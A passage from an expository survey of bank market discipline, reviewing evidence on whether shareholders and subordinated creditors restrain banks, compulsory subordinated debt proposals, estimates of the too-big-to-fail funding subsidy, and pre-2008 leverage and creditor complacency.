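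However, the label "perverse" can be misleading. Share prices rose when a bank unexpectedly raised its dividend, so a bank that held its dividend down after a bad quarter counts as defying its shareholders under the test. But investors may have welcomed dividend increases mainly as a sign that the bank was healthy. A weakened bank that keeps its cash is doing what its creditors and supervisors would want.

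Bliss and Flannery also tried a looser test, in which they checked only whether the estimates pointed in a consistent direction. Across 36 comparisons, shareholders' influence was consistently beneficial in 8 and consistently perverse in 4. For bondholders the figures were 8 and 7, which gives little support to the hope that bondholders in particular would restrain banks.

They described their main results as inconclusive, not as proof that investors have no influence. Besides missing deterrence, the test would miss managers who dealt with every problem before the quarter ended. It could also fail if troubled banks needed different remedies. If one should sell shares and another should stop lending, an average across banks may show neither response clearly. In the first years of the sample, many bondholders still expected a rescue, so they had little reason to object.

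They still firmly advised supervisors not to rely on investors to limit risk unless there was specific evidence that investors can influence managers in normal conditions. That advice seems right even if the test was weak, because if a supervisor wrongly relies on investors, nobody restrains the bank.

Rajan suggested looking for larger, less frequent responses, such as firing managers. Some evidence of this kind comes from Texas, where many banks failed in the 1980s. Bliss cites research showing that managers who were probably responsible for a failure tended not to find another job in banking, while those who probably weren't to blame often did. This gives managers a personal reason to keep their bank from failing, but the penalty comes from potential employers, after the bank has failed.

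### Does subordinated debt help a weak bank recover?

Ashcraft (2006), in *Does the Market Discipline Banks?*, tried to separate investors' pressure from supervisors' by using the capital rules. Supervisors counted both equity and subordinated debt as capital, but only equity protects subordinated creditors from losses. Suppose one bank has 8 of equity and another has 6 of equity and 2 of subordinated debt. Both have capital of 8 and should face similar pressure from supervisors, but only the second has subordinated creditors to satisfy. It also has less equity, which gives its shareholders more reason to take risks. Comparing the two banks therefore shows whether the creditors' restraint outweighs the shareholders' greater incentive to take risks.

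Ashcraft treated a bank as distressed if its problem loans exceeded about 40% of its capital. About 61% of distressed banks were still distressed a year later. Over the whole period from 1984 to 2004, a bank with 10 percentage points more debt in its capital was about 1.6 percentage points more likely to remain distressed. But after the reforms of 1991 made rescues of subordinated creditors less likely, banks with more debt in their capital recovered more often.

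This could still reflect which banks had debt rather than any effect of the debt. A bank that writes off bad loans loses equity, which automatically raises the share of debt in its capital and makes debt look harmful. Investors may also lend only to banks they expect to recover, which makes debt look helpful. To avoid both problems, Ashcraft used state corporate income taxes. Interest is tax-deductible, so banks in high-tax states have a reason to use more debt that is unrelated to their prospects. A tax rate one point higher was associated with a debt share about 0.4 points higher, against an average of only 0.6. Ashcraft then predicted each bank's debt from taxes and the bank's other characteristics, and tested whether the predicted amount was related to recovery.

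On this test, 10 points more debt reduced a distressed holding company's chance of still being in distress a year later by about 21 points. That is surprisingly large, since the simple comparison had found almost no benefit for holding companies. The method assumes that state taxes affect recovery only through debt, but high taxes also leave less profit to rebuild capital. Holding companies facing higher taxes had less debt, so this alone could explain why those with less debt recovered more slowly. Ashcraft's best reply is that at the banks themselves, higher taxes went with more debt, so the lost profit would make debt look less helpful there.

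The published version, *Does the market discipline banks?* (Ashcraft, 2008), was less favorable. It found that subordinated debt reduced distress and failure at banks owned by a holding company, where the investor also controlled the bank through its shares. Subordinated debt had the same effect at independent banks before the first Basel Accord of 1988, when their bonds came with restrictive covenants. At independent banks after the Accord, and at holding companies themselves, replacing equity with subordinated debt made distress and failure more likely. The draft had found almost the reverse for independent banks, with the greatest benefit after 1991. A result that changes this much between versions is fragile, so the draft's large estimates deserve little weight.

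The finding about holding companies has some independent support. Belkhir (2013), in *Do subordinated debt holders discipline bank risk-taking?*, studied how American banks managed risk, using around 500,000 quarterly observations from 1995 to 2009. Banks with more subordinated debt made more careful decisions only when their parent company held the debt. Independent banks with more subordinated debt made decisions that looked like moral hazard. Belkhir also found that protection for banks considered too big to fail prevented discipline even when a parent held the debt.

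Unlike most bondholders, a parent company owns the bank's shares and can replace its managers, so it can influence the bank without relying on the bond market. These results suggest that control matters more than the price of debt, which weakens the idea that ordinary bondholders can restrain a bank by asking for a higher yield.

Evidence from other countries is more encouraging. Nguyen (2013), *The disciplinary effect of subordinated debt on bank risk taking*, compared listed banks around the world between 2002 and 2008 and found that subordinated debt reduced risk-taking, though seemingly only in countries where bank regulation and economic development were above a certain level. Comparing countries shows how similar debt works under different rules, but countries with stronger regulation also differ in many other ways. Careful banks may also find subordinated debt easier to sell, which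 could explain some of its link with lower risk. If the threshold is real, investors add to the restraint on banks only where regulation is already good enough, so their pressure can't make up for weak regulation.

### How banks escape the pressure

Bank managers under pressure from investors can reduce risk or find funders who don't mind it. Billett, Garfinkel and O'Neal (1998), in *The cost of market versus regulatory discipline in banking*, studied which they chose when the rating agency Moody's downgraded their bank's debt. Downgrades are useful for studying this choice because they have known dates and make uninsured borrowing more expensive. The table shows the average changes at 109 holding companies downgraded between 1990 and 1995, measured over the quarter of the downgrade.

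| | Average change |
|---|---|
| Total assets | −1.6% |
| Total liabilities | −1.6% |
| Insured deposits | +1.4% |
| Uninsured deposits | −6.6% |
| Commercial paper (short-term borrowing without collateral) | −27.9% |

The figure for commercial paper covers only the 78 companies that had some outstanding. The banks did shrink a little, so investors' pressure may have had some effect on their size. But they also shifted towards insured deposits, as did the failing bank that Martin and colleagues later studied.

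Switching to insured funding was cheap because deposit insurance premiums hardly rose with risk. At the end of 1996, 95% of insured banks paid no premium, and only 85 of 9,852 paid more than 10 basis points. Supervisors could still penalize riskier banks, but Billett and colleagues knew of no penalty that depended on how much of a bank's funding was insured.

Share prices suggest that investors understood this. Across 59 downgrades with no other important news at the same time, shares fell by an average of 1.1% more than expected over three days. The loss was 2.6% at banks that relied less on insured deposits and zero at those that relied more on them. Investors may have learned different things from downgrades in the two groups, and nearly all of these cases date from the recession of 1990 and 1991. Still, we would expect this difference if insured deposits protected shareholders from the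 cost of greater risk. Market discipline would then be weakest at the banks with the most insured funding, where the public has the most to lose.

### Proposals for compulsory subordinated debt

Billett and colleagues suggested requiring banks to keep a minimum amount of uninsured funding, to stop them from avoiding investors. Several economists wanted that funding to be subordinated debt. The US Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee, a group of independent experts, strongly supported the idea in its response to the Basel Committee's 1999 proposals. Under a version by the economist Charles Calomiris, a member of the committee, banks would have to fund at least about 2% of their assets with subordinated debt that paid no more than half a percentage point above a safe rate. Part of the debt would mature every month.

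The limit on the yield prevents a bank from simply paying investors more and carrying on as before. Suppose a bank with assets of 100 must hold subordinated debt equal to 2% of its assets, and one twenty-fourth of its 2 of debt matures each month. If investors think the bank is too risky to lend to at the permitted rate, it can't replace the debt that matures. After six months it has 1.5 left, enough to support assets of only 75, so it must either shrink by a quarter or persuade investors that it has become safer. This puts far more pressure on the bank than a higher yield would, but acts more slowly than a run.

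A strict limit on bank bond yields would also punish sound banks when investors avoided all bank debt. After Russia defaulted in August 1998, bank bonds became much harder to trade, whatever the condition of the issuing bank. Such a limit could have forced many banks to cut lending at once.

A 1999 Federal Reserve staff study concluded that a well-designed requirement for banks to issue subordinated debt was feasible and would probably add significant discipline. The joint report to Congress by the Federal Reserve and US Treasury in December 2000 was more cautious. Three-quarters of the 20 largest bank holding companies already had subordinated debt worth at least 2% of their risk-weighted assets, the minimum in many proposals. Requiring more would protect the deposit insurer only if the new debt replaced deposits rather than other uninsured borrowing. The report also recommended waiting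 to see how the 1991 reforms worked in a recession and what the new Basel accord would require.

The strongest argument for a mandate was that it would have made riskier banks raise money from investors in difficult periods, such as 1988 to 1991, when they had tended to stay out of the market. But issuing would have cost them most at those times, and the Federal Reserve and US Treasury found no research they could use to weigh the benefit against the cost.

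The Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee's *Requiring Large Banks To Issue Subordinated Debt* (2001) responded that the agencies' report accepted the evidence that voluntarily issued subordinated debt encourages discipline, yet the agencies still declined to require banks to issue it. They had said they might recommend a law if better evidence appeared, but no mandate followed. Argentina began requiring banks to issue such debt in the late 1990s, but the country's financial collapse in 2001 left little time to learn from the requirement.

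### Did supervisors act on market signals?

American supervisors used bond prices without needing a mandate. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had been tracking the subordinated debt spreads of 25 large holding companies since 1993. Each quarter it ranked them and sent the results to senior officials and to examiners at large banks. According to the Federal Reserve and US Treasury, changes in spreads led to three or four discussions a quarter between examiners and headquarters. After some of these discussions, staff checked a bank's spread weekly, daily or even twice a day, and then raised the matter with its managers.

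Market signals therefore prompted supervisors to ask questions. But in every such case, supervisors then acted on their own assessment of the bank, and the report gives no example of a bank that reduced its risk as a result. The Federal Reserve also followed spreads, along with default estimates based on share prices. When the two measures conflicted, as they did several times, staff spent considerable time discussing whether they were comparable and the models' assumptions.

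Supervisors may also have reasons not to act on a warning they believe. Bliss noted that a bank's failure can look like its supervisor's failure, which tempts supervisors to wait and hope. During the American savings and loan crises, the regulator deliberately let weak lenders stay open in 1981 and 1982, and Congress required further leniency in 1987. Better market signals would not have solved that problem. The Federal Reserve and US Treasury thought that ending such delays was perhaps the least certain benefit of compulsory subordinated debt, since most proposals still let supervisors decide when to close a bank.

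## How large was the funding subsidy of banks thought too big to fail?

When creditors expect a government to rescue a bank, they lend to it at lower interest rates than its risk would otherwise justify. Economists call this expected support an implicit guarantee if no law promises the rescue. The funding subsidy is the resulting reduction in the bank's borrowing costs.

Several estimates put the subsidy to the largest American banks at around one percentage point in 2009, at the height of the crisis. Estimates for 2013 are mostly much lower, and only some of them show large banks still borrowing more cheaply than small ones.

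### How the chance of a rescue affects the spread

Suppose a bank has a probability p of becoming insolvent within a year. If it does, the government repays its creditors in full with probability π. Otherwise they lose a fraction L of what they lent. To break even on average, creditors need a spread of roughly:

*spread = p × (1 − π) × L*

Here p is the probability that market prices imply. It is usually higher than the true probability because investors charge extra for losses that tend to come when their other investments are also doing badly. The formula also ignores liquidity and taxes.

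In the table, p is 1% and L is 60%. The subsidy is the spread the bank would pay if no rescue were expected, minus the spread it actually pays.

| Chance of rescue (π) | Spread, basis points | Subsidy, basis points | Yearly subsidy on $1 trillion of debt | Rise in spread if p doubles, basis points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 0 | $0 | 60 |
| 80% | 12 | 48 | $4.8 billion | 12 |
| 95% | 3 | 57 | $5.7 billion | 3 |

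If a reform lowers creditors' estimate of the chance of a rescue from 95% to 80%, the spread on the bank's debt quadruples. The bank still keeps $4.8 billion of its $5.7 billion subsidy, even though the wider spread could look like a revival of market discipline.

The last column shows how much more a bank pays each year for taking more risk. With no guarantee, doubling the chance of insolvency costs a bank with $1 trillion of debt another $6 billion a year. If creditors are 95% sure of a rescue, the same increase in risk costs only $0.3 billion. The guarantee makes the spread a weaker signal of risk to outsiders and reduces the penalty that might restrain managers.

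The subsidy equals p × π × L, so it can change with the bank's health even if creditors' belief in a rescue stays the same. Suppose creditors always put the chance of a rescue at 80%. If a crisis raises p from 1% to 4%, the subsidy rises from 48 to 192 basis points. If the bank then raises enough capital to lower p to 0.25%, the subsidy falls to 12 basis points.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2014) used a slightly fuller formula in its April *Global Financial Stability Report*. The formula allows for creditors losing some money even in a rescue. If they were 95% sure of a rescue but expected to lose 10% of their money in it, the spread in the example would be 12.5 basis points. An 80% chance of a full rescue gives almost the same spread, so a researcher can't work out what creditors believe from the spread alone.

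### Comparing large and small borrowers

The most direct way to estimate the subsidy is to compare what large and small banks pay to borrow. *Evidence from the Bond Market on Banks’ “Too-Big-to-Fail” Subsidy* (Santos, 2014) makes this comparison for 436 bonds that American banks issued between 1985 and 2009. The five largest banks paid 41 basis points less than the others, after adjusting for each bond's credit rating, maturity and size, and for market conditions at issue.

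Large companies may borrow more cheaply for reasons unrelated to rescues, such as being more diversified than their ratings reflect. Santos therefore checked whether the five largest non-bank financial companies and the five largest non-financial companies had a similar discount. The table gives the results in basis points. A negative figure means that the banks' discount was smaller than that of the other industry's largest firms.

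| Bonds | Discount of the five largest banks | Excess over the discount in other finance | Excess over the discount outside finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 41 | 18 (not significant) | −16 (not significant) |
| Rated AA | 121 | 92 | 53 (not significant) |
| Rated A | 31 | 16 (not significant) | 50 |

Santos concluded that investors thought the largest banks were more likely to be rescued than other large firms. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the discount. Only two of the six comparisons with other industries clearly favor banks, and neither of the two that pool all ratings does. Santos had a good reason to separate the ratings, since a third of non-financial companies' bonds were below investment grade and none of the five largest banks' bonds were, but separating them left only 66 AA-rated bank bonds.

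Comparing bonds with the same rating can also understate the subsidy, because the ratings may already reflect an expected rescue, as in Morgan and Stiroh's study.

Guaranteed banks may also take more risk, which would make a comparison with ordinary banks understate the subsidy. In the example, an ordinary bank with a 1% chance of insolvency pays 60 basis points. A large bank with an 80% chance of rescue pays 24 if it has let its chance of insolvency rise to 2%, so the gap between them is 36. Without the guarantee the large bank would pay 120, so its subsidy is 96. If its chance of insolvency rose to 5%, it would also pay 60, and the comparison would show no subsidy.

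The IMF found that the largest American banks had a funding advantage when it compared them only with banks of similar leverage. Without that adjustment, they appeared to pay more to borrow than other banks for most of the decade to 2013, and some observers took this as evidence that they had no subsidy. But the largest banks also had higher leverage and issued longer bonds, which made the two groups hard to compare directly.

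Other comparisons have mostly found that large banks pay less for funding. In Senate testimony about research with Viral Acharya and Joseph Warburton, Anginer (2014) reported that the largest financial institutions had a funding advantage of about 30 basis points on average between 1990 and 2012, and more than 100 in 2009. Santos cites Stefan Jacewitz and Jonathan Pogach's finding that the largest banks paid a risk premium on uninsured deposits 15 to 40 basis points lower than other banks did between 2005 and 2008.

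Zaghini (2014), in *Bank Bonds*, studied 5,500 bonds and found that large institutions still paid less when they issued them. But since the start of the crisis, investors had charged a higher premium to systemically important banks, those whose failure would do the most damage. Size may therefore be a poor guide to which banks creditors thought were protected.

### Estimates from credit ratings and default swaps

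Another method compares two ratings that an agency may give the same bank, one for its strength without help and a higher one that includes expected government support. Researchers convert the difference into a yield spread. If support raises a bank's rating from BBB to A, for example, and BBB bonds have historically yielded 50 basis points more than A bonds, the estimated subsidy is 50 basis points.

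This controls for anything about the bank that the agency includes in its rating without support. But agencies judge support partly from past rescues, so ratings can lag behind changes in policy. Agencies can also disagree about how much support to assume. In November 2013, Moody's sharply reduced the support it assumed for systemically important banks, so an estimate based on its ratings could differ greatly from one based on Fitch's.

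Estimates of the subsidy also depend heavily on how credit ratings are converted into borrowing costs. For 2011 and 2012, the IMF valued the subsidy to the largest American banks at about $15 billion using the historical link between ratings and spreads. Using the same ratings but a more recent estimate of that link, it arrived at $70 billion.

A third method compares a bank's share price with the price of a credit default swap (CDS), a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults. The price of a CDS, called the spread, should fall if traders expect the government to save the bank's creditors. Shareholders may still lose everything in such a rescue, so the IMF used share prices to estimate the chance of distress, with a model like the one behind distance to default. It then calculated what the CDS spread would be without government support. If the calculated spread is 60 basis points and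 the actual one is 12, the estimated subsidy is 48 basis points.

This method compares two prices for the same bank, so it doesn't require a small bank that is otherwise just like a large one. Any real advantage of size should show up in both prices. On this measure, the average subsidy in advanced economies was about 30 basis points between 2005 and 2013, and rose to about 60 in 2009. In the United States, the estimated subsidy to investment banks rose after the government helped rescue Bear Stearns in March 2008, then fell to zero in the month after Lehman Brothers collapsed.

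The method is less reliable in a crisis, when CDS prices may also reflect a shortage of buyers or fear that the seller of protection will fail. It also assumes that a rescue leaves shareholders with nothing, but the American and British governments put capital into several banks without wiping out their shareholders. If investors expected such help, share prices would understate the danger and the estimated subsidy would be too low.

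### What shareholders gained

Cheap borrowing raises a bank's profits, so a guarantee should also benefit its shareholders. O'Hara and Shaw (1990) studied how share prices reacted to the Comptroller's 1984 statement that the eleven largest banks were too big to fail. *Too-Systemic-to-Fail* (Kelly, Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh, 2016) reports that they found large gains for shareholders of the protected banks and losses for shareholders of the banks left out.

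This method compares the same banks just before and just after news about the guarantee, rather than comparing large banks with small ones. But a share price reacts only to what investors didn't already expect. If they had thought a rescue 70% likely and the announcement raised that to 95%, the reaction would leave out most of the guarantee's value. The reaction also combines many years of savings. If a bank expected to save $100 million a year forever and investors discounted the savings at 10%, the bank would be worth $1 billion more.

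News that is good for creditors can be bad for shareholders. JPMorgan Chase's purchase of Bear Stearns protected Bear's creditors but almost wiped out its shareholders. The IMF notes that on the day of the deal, financial companies' share prices fell abnormally but their CDS spreads did not.

Merger prices provide another estimate. If a bank can become too big to fail by buying a rival, it should be willing to pay more for that rival. Santos cites a 2007 study by Elijah Brewer and Julapa Jagtiani, who estimated that buyers paid about $14 billion extra in nine such mergers between 1991 and 2004, a lump sum equivalent to $1.4 billion a year at a 10% discount rate. But buyers also pay for cost savings and a larger market share, and sometimes they pay too much. The study's title mentions "other benefits" that a bank might gain by growing.

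Bond prices give some support to the rescue explanation. María Fabiana Penas and Haluk Unal, also cited by Santos, found that bondholders gained most when a medium-sized bank's merger might make it too big to fail. Only these banks later saved money on new bonds. Bondholders don't share in higher profits, so their gains suggest that the merged bank's debt had become safer. Greater diversification could also have made it safer.

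### What option prices implied

Kelly and colleagues used put options to look for a guarantee covering the whole financial sector. A put option gives its owner the right to sell something at a fixed price, so it works like insurance against a fall in price. An investor could insure against a crash in bank shares by buying a put on each bank or one put on an index of the whole sector.

Suppose an investor owns one share in each of two banks, each priced at 100. A separate put on each share insures it against a fall below 80, while an index put insures the pair against a fall below a combined 160. If one share drops to 40 and the other rises to 120, the separate puts pay 40 and the index put pays nothing. If both drop to 40, the separate puts pay 80 in total, and so does the index put. So when banks are likely to crash together, the two kinds of insurance should cost nearly the same.

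Separate puts on individual banks became more expensive relative to a put on the bank index during the crisis, even though bank shares moved closely together. Between 2003 and 2007, the separate puts never cost more than 3.3 cents extra per dollar insured. By March 2009, they cost 12.4 cents extra. Kelly and colleagues argue that index insurance became less valuable because investors expected the government to prevent a collapse of the whole sector, but not to save every bank.

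Other evidence supports their explanation. Over the five days after announcements that made a rescue more likely, the gap grew by about 0.75 cents more than models and other industries would predict. It shrank by 0.89 cents after announcements that made a rescue less likely. No abnormal gap appeared between 2000 and 2002, when technology shares fell about as far but nobody expected a government rescue.

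Kelly and colleagues then built a model to estimate what insurance would have cost without the guarantee. An index put would have cost an average of 26.6 cents per dollar insured instead of 7.2. For the whole American financial sector, the difference came to $282 billion, or 16.4% of the market value of its shares.

That is the value to shareholders of protection against a crash, not the amount that banks saved on their debt. The study's biggest drop in the gap followed the Treasury's announcement in October 2008 that it would put up to $250 billion into banks. The new capital presumably made creditors safer, but it diluted existing shareholders. The total also depends heavily on the model, which assumes that banks would take the same risks without the guarantee. Kelly and colleagues describe their dollar estimates as coarse.

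Smaller banks shared most of this protection. After adjusting for risk, puts on the largest tenth of banks were 0.52 cents per dollar cheaper than puts on other banks during the crisis, a small difference compared with the 19.4 cents for the sector as a whole.

### Did investors accept lower returns on the largest banks' shares?

If a guarantee protects shareholders from disasters, they should accept a lower average return. Gandhi and Lustig (2015), in *Size Anomalies in U.S. Bank Stock Returns*, found that shares of the largest American commercial banks earned significantly lower returns than those of smaller banks, after allowing for standard measures of risk. This is surprising because the largest banks also had higher leverage, which normally makes shares riskier and leads investors to demand a higher return.

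In a 2010 draft, Gandhi and Lustig estimated the gap in share returns between the largest and smallest banks at nearly 8 percentage points and attributed 6.35 points of it to the guarantee. The published abstract gives neither figure. Shares fund only a small part of a bank, so these figures aren't comparable with a discount on all its debt.

The method works only if researchers have measured all the other risks correctly. For example, small banks might do especially badly in a regional recession, and their shareholders would want a higher return for that risk even if large banks had no guarantee. Other researchers have found a similar pattern in many countries, but the American result is not settled, judging by the title of Amit Goyal's 2017 paper, *No Size Anomalies in U.S. Bank Stock Returns*.

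### The official estimates of 2014

The IMF gave more weight to its estimates based on ratings and credit default swaps than to simple comparisons of bond spreads. It put the subsidy in 2013 at about 15 basis points in the United States, 25 to 60 in Japan, 20 to 60 in the United Kingdom and 60 to 90 in the euro area. The high European figures partly reflected the government debt crisis there, which had made bank distress more likely.

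The IMF also estimated the dollar value of the subsidy for 2011 and 2012 to global systemically important banks, the banks whose failure international regulators consider most dangerous. Its estimates were $15 billion to $70 billion in the United States, $25 billion to $110 billion in Japan, $20 billion to $110 billion in the United Kingdom and $90 billion to $300 billion in the euro area.

The IMF calculated its ratings-based figures by multiplying the saving in basis points by everything these banks owed. About half of that was deposits, many of them officially insured, so the figures may overstate the implicit guarantee. But they also leave out the banks' large off-balance-sheet commitments and all the smaller institutions that creditors might expect a government to save.

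In *Large Bank Holding Companies* (2014), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, used only American banks and the spreads on their ordinary unsecured bonds. GAO estimated what a company with $1 trillion of assets would pay to borrow compared with an otherwise similar one with $10 billion. It controlled for credit risk, how easily investors could trade the bonds and several other features. Because there was no obviously correct way to measure these, GAO ran 42 versions of the model for each year from 2006 to 2013.

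In all 42 models, the larger company paid less for funding, by 17 to 630 basis points in 2008 and by 30 to 628 in 2009. By 2013, it still paid less in 12 of the models, by as much as 196 basis points, but paid up to 63 basis points more in the other 30.

Much of the disagreement came from how GAO defined a large bank. When it used total assets, the larger company paid between 23 and 59 basis points more in most of the 2013 models. The larger company paid 161 to 196 basis points less when GAO divided banks into those above and below $50 billion of assets. A straight-line measure of size assumes that every extra billion dollars of assets has the same effect. That assumption is wrong if creditors think every bank above a certain size is safe, but nobody knows what that size is. The 16 earlier studies that GAO reviewed used cutoffs from $50 billion to $500 billion.

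### Could large banks borrow cheaply without a guarantee?

Skeptics argue that many of these studies mistake ordinary advantages of size for a subsidy. A large bank can spread its loans over more industries and regions and issue larger bonds, which are easier to sell, so investors accept a lower yield. It may also have lower costs. One study cited by the IMF found that when banks with more than $100 billion of assets expanded, their costs rose by about 20% less than the average bank's. Other research suggests that some of this apparent efficiency comes from the subsidy itself.

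The Clearing House, the large banks' trade association, made a similar case about bond spreads. Its *New Study on Bank Bond Spreads Finds No Evidence of TBTF Effects* (2014) reported that earlier differences in funding costs had disappeared by 2013, and that factors other than expected rescues could explain any that remained. The association sponsored the study, which the consultants Oliver Wyman carried out, so the banks had an interest in the result. Still, the finding is consistent with most of GAO's models for that year.

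American Action Forum's *Examining the GAO Report on Expectations of Government Support* (2014), Senate testimony on the GAO study, called measuring the subsidy an "elusive quest" because so many other factors affect funding costs. It also described past government help as erratic, reaching small firms as well as large ones and companies outside finance. Creditors may therefore never have been certain of a rescue, but even an uncertain guarantee can lower a bank's funding costs. In the earlier example, the spread falls from 60 basis points to 30 if creditors think a rescue is only 50% likely.

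Ordinary advantages of size could explain a steady discount of 20 or 30 basis points in normal times, but they explain less convincingly why the discount grew so much in 2008 and 2009. GAO controlled for the higher value investors place on easily traded bonds in a panic and still found a discount in every model. However, some of the discount in those years reflected support that governments were already openly giving banks through emergency programs.

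A large bank may also face extra costs that partly offset a subsidy. One bank reported, either to GAO or in its accounts, that a new formula for deposit insurance premiums had increased its premiums by $600 million in 2011. Such charges can make competition between large and small banks fairer, but they give creditors a reason to watch the bank only if they also change what creditors expect to lose.

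### Why the estimates differ so widely

The table brings the main estimates together. Figures in basis points (bp) are yearly savings on borrowing unless it says otherwise.

| Method | Source | Period | Country | Estimated size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bond spreads, five largest banks against the rest | Santos | 1985–2009 | United States | 41 bp |
| Bond spreads, largest financial firms against others | Anginer | 1990–2012 | United States | About 30 bp, or $30 billion a year; over 100 bp and $150 billion in 2009 |
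| Rates on uninsured deposits | Jacewitz and Pogach, cited by Santos | 2005–08 | United States | 15–40 bp |
| Bond spreads, 42 models | GAO | 2008 | United States | 17–630 bp |
| Bond spreads, 42 models | GAO | 2009 | United States | 30–628 bp |
| Bond spreads, 42 models | GAO | 2013 | United States | From 196 bp saved to 63 bp extra cost |
| Bond spreads | The Clearing House | 2013 | United States | No difference |
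| Credit ratings | IMF | 2013 | US; UK; Japan; euro area | 15; 20; 25; 60 bp |
| Default swaps and share prices | IMF | 2013 | US; UK; Japan; euro area | 15; 60; 60; 90 bp |
| Both IMF methods, in dollars | IMF | 2011–12 | US; UK; Japan; euro area | $15–70 billion; $20–110 billion; $25–110 billion; $90–300 billion |
| Share price reactions | O'Hara and Shaw, cited by Kelly and colleagues | 1984 | United States | Gains for protected banks, losses for others |
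| Merger prices | Brewer and Jagtiani, cited by Santos | 1991–2004 | United States | $14 billion in total for nine mergers |
| Option prices | Kelly and colleagues | 2007–09 | United States | $282 billion of crash protection for shareholders |
| Returns on bank shares | Gandhi and Lustig, draft | Before late 2010 | United States | 6.35 percentage points of return |

The largest and smallest estimates often measure different things. The $282 billion estimate from option prices is the value of insurance to shareholders across the financial sector, while the $14 billion estimate from mergers is what the owners of a few banks paid for many years of expected benefits. Neither can be compared directly with a yearly saving on debt.

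Estimates of that saving depend heavily on the date, because the subsidy rises with the chance of insolvency. They also depend on the comparison group. If creditors expect the government to rescue smaller banks too, comparing large banks with small ones measures only the difference between their subsidies. In the worked example, a small bank with a 30% chance of rescue pays 42 basis points and a large one with an 80% chance pays 12. The gap is 30 basis points, but the large bank's subsidy is 48. The IMF thought this was a real problem because it found that other large banks received subsidies similar to those of the systemically important ones.

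Estimates of the subsidy in dollars also differ because they depend on which liabilities are counted. A saving of 30 basis points is worth $30 billion a year on $10 trillion of liabilities, but only $15 billion if half of those liabilities are insured deposits that would be cheap anyway. Basis-point estimates are therefore a better guide to how much a guarantee distorted prices.

### Had creditors stopped expecting rescues?

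A lower subsidy in 2013 could mean that creditors expected fewer rescues or just that banks had become safer. Both official studies tried to separate these explanations by estimating how large the subsidy would be if banks were in trouble again.

The IMF estimated the subsidy for a bank whose rating without support was just below investment grade. In the United States, it was about 75 basis points in 2013, five times the figure for the average large bank. It was higher than before the crisis, mainly because rating agencies had come to expect more support for investment banks. In the euro area, the subsidy was about 60 basis points, and expected support had declined slightly.

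When GAO raised credit risk in its 2013 models to the average level of 2008, the balance of results reversed. The larger company paid less in 30 of the 42 models and more in 12, though only 10 of the 30 discounts were statistically significant. All 42 models had shown a discount in 2008 itself, so GAO thought that creditors' expectations had also changed to some extent.

Neither exercise is conclusive, because ratings adjust slowly and the relationships between spreads and risk that GAO estimated in a calm year might not hold in a crisis. But both suggest that much of the subsidy had disappeared because banks were healthier, and that some of it would return if banks weakened.

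## Why did creditors not restrain leverage before 2008?

Creditors who expect a rescue have little reason to object to leverage. But many who lent to banks and investment banks before 2008 had no promise of one, and some lost most of their money.

The evidence supports different explanations for different creditors. Bondholders of the largest commercial banks probably counted on the government to protect them. Overnight lenders relied on their collateral and on being able to withdraw before others, while buyers of top-rated mortgage securities relied on the ratings. Nearly all of them also underestimated the losses that a nationwide fall in house prices would cause. The other explanations can't account for how calm markets were in early 2007 without this mistake.

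### How leverage grew

GAO's *Financial Markets Regulation* (2009) compared five large American investment banks (Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley) with five large bank holding companies (Bank of America, Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Wachovia and Wells Fargo). The table gives each group's total assets divided by its total equity.

| Year | Investment banks | Bank holding companies |
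|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 28.6 | 14.2 |
| 2000 | 22.5 | 14.3 |
| 2002 | 22.5 | 13.3 |
| 2003 | 21.1 | 13.7 |
| 2004 | 24.0 | 11.7 |
| 2005 | 24.8 | 12.2 |
| 2006 | 25.8 | 12.1 |
| 2007 | 30.5 | 13.4 |

At a leverage ratio of 30.5 to 1, a 3.3% loss on assets wipes out the equity. But the investment banks' ratio was still lower in 2006 than in 1998, even though their assets had grown from $1.1 trillion to $3.7 trillion. In 2007 they added another $618 billion of assets while their equity fell slightly. The accounts for that year include losses from after the crisis began, so creditors had less warning from this ratio than the final figure suggests.

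Kalemli-Ozcan, Sorensen and Yesiltas (2012), in *Leverage Across Firms, Banks and Countries*, found the same contrast in data from many countries. Leverage rose at investment banks before the crisis, but not at the typical commercial bank. Some European banks were exceptions. The economist Hyun Song Shin calculated that leverage at Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, rose from about 23 in 1998 to 58 in June 2007. Deutsche Bank's assets at the end of 2007 were more than 50 times its equity. That ratio overstates the gap with American banks, because European accounting rules allow less offsetting of derivatives.

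GAO pointed out that the reported ratios also treat all assets as equally risky and ignore commitments that banks keep off their balance sheets. Bass (2010), a hedge-fund manager, calculated that Citigroup's leverage at the end of 2007 was 68 to 1 after including those commitments and counting only tangible common equity, the strictest measure of shareholders' money. That calculation treats commitments as loans already made, so the result is closer to an upper limit than a best estimate.

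Bear Stearns's ratio of assets to tangible equity was 38 to 1, according to an opening statement at a hearing of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010), which Congress set up to investigate the crisis. Bear sold assets at the end of each quarter and bought them back soon afterwards to make its published leverage look lower. Its former treasurer told the commission that this "window dressing" kept creditors and rating agencies happy. Creditors could have noticed, since the firm's annual report disclosed that its year-end balance sheet was smaller than its monthly average.

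### How calm creditors were

In early 2007, a five-year credit default swap on most large American banks and investment banks cost roughly 10 to 30 basis points a year. If traders expected to lose 60% in a default and saw no chance of a rescue, a price of 20 basis points implied about a 1 in 300 chance of default each year.

Min (2015), in *Understanding the Failures of Market Discipline*, collected evidence that other markets were just as calm:

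- **Default swaps:** Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) examined prices for 16 large American and European firms in *The Turner Review* (2009). They had suggested that risks were "at historically low not historically high levels".
- **Subordinated debt:** Lee, Miller and Yeager found that between 2002 and 2007, banks with more bad loans, leverage or property lending did not pay higher yields. Studies of the 1990s had found that riskier banks did pay more.
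- **Lending between banks:** The gap between the three-month interbank rate and the expected overnight rate stayed low until the summer of 2007. Banks are known to have manipulated the interbank rate, but it moved closely with other measures of their borrowing costs.
- **Mortgage securities:** Indices of default swaps on AAA-rated subprime securities (those backed by loans to borrowers with weak credit) traded close to full value until July 2007.

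The trouble in subprime lending was public by April 2007. House prices had begun to fall in 2006. Ownit, the eleventh-largest subprime lender, collapsed that December, and New Century, one of the largest, filed for bankruptcy the following April. Min argues that these failures should have raised borrowing costs for large firms such as Merrill Lynch, Lehman and Citigroup, which had financed many subprime lenders and bought their loans.

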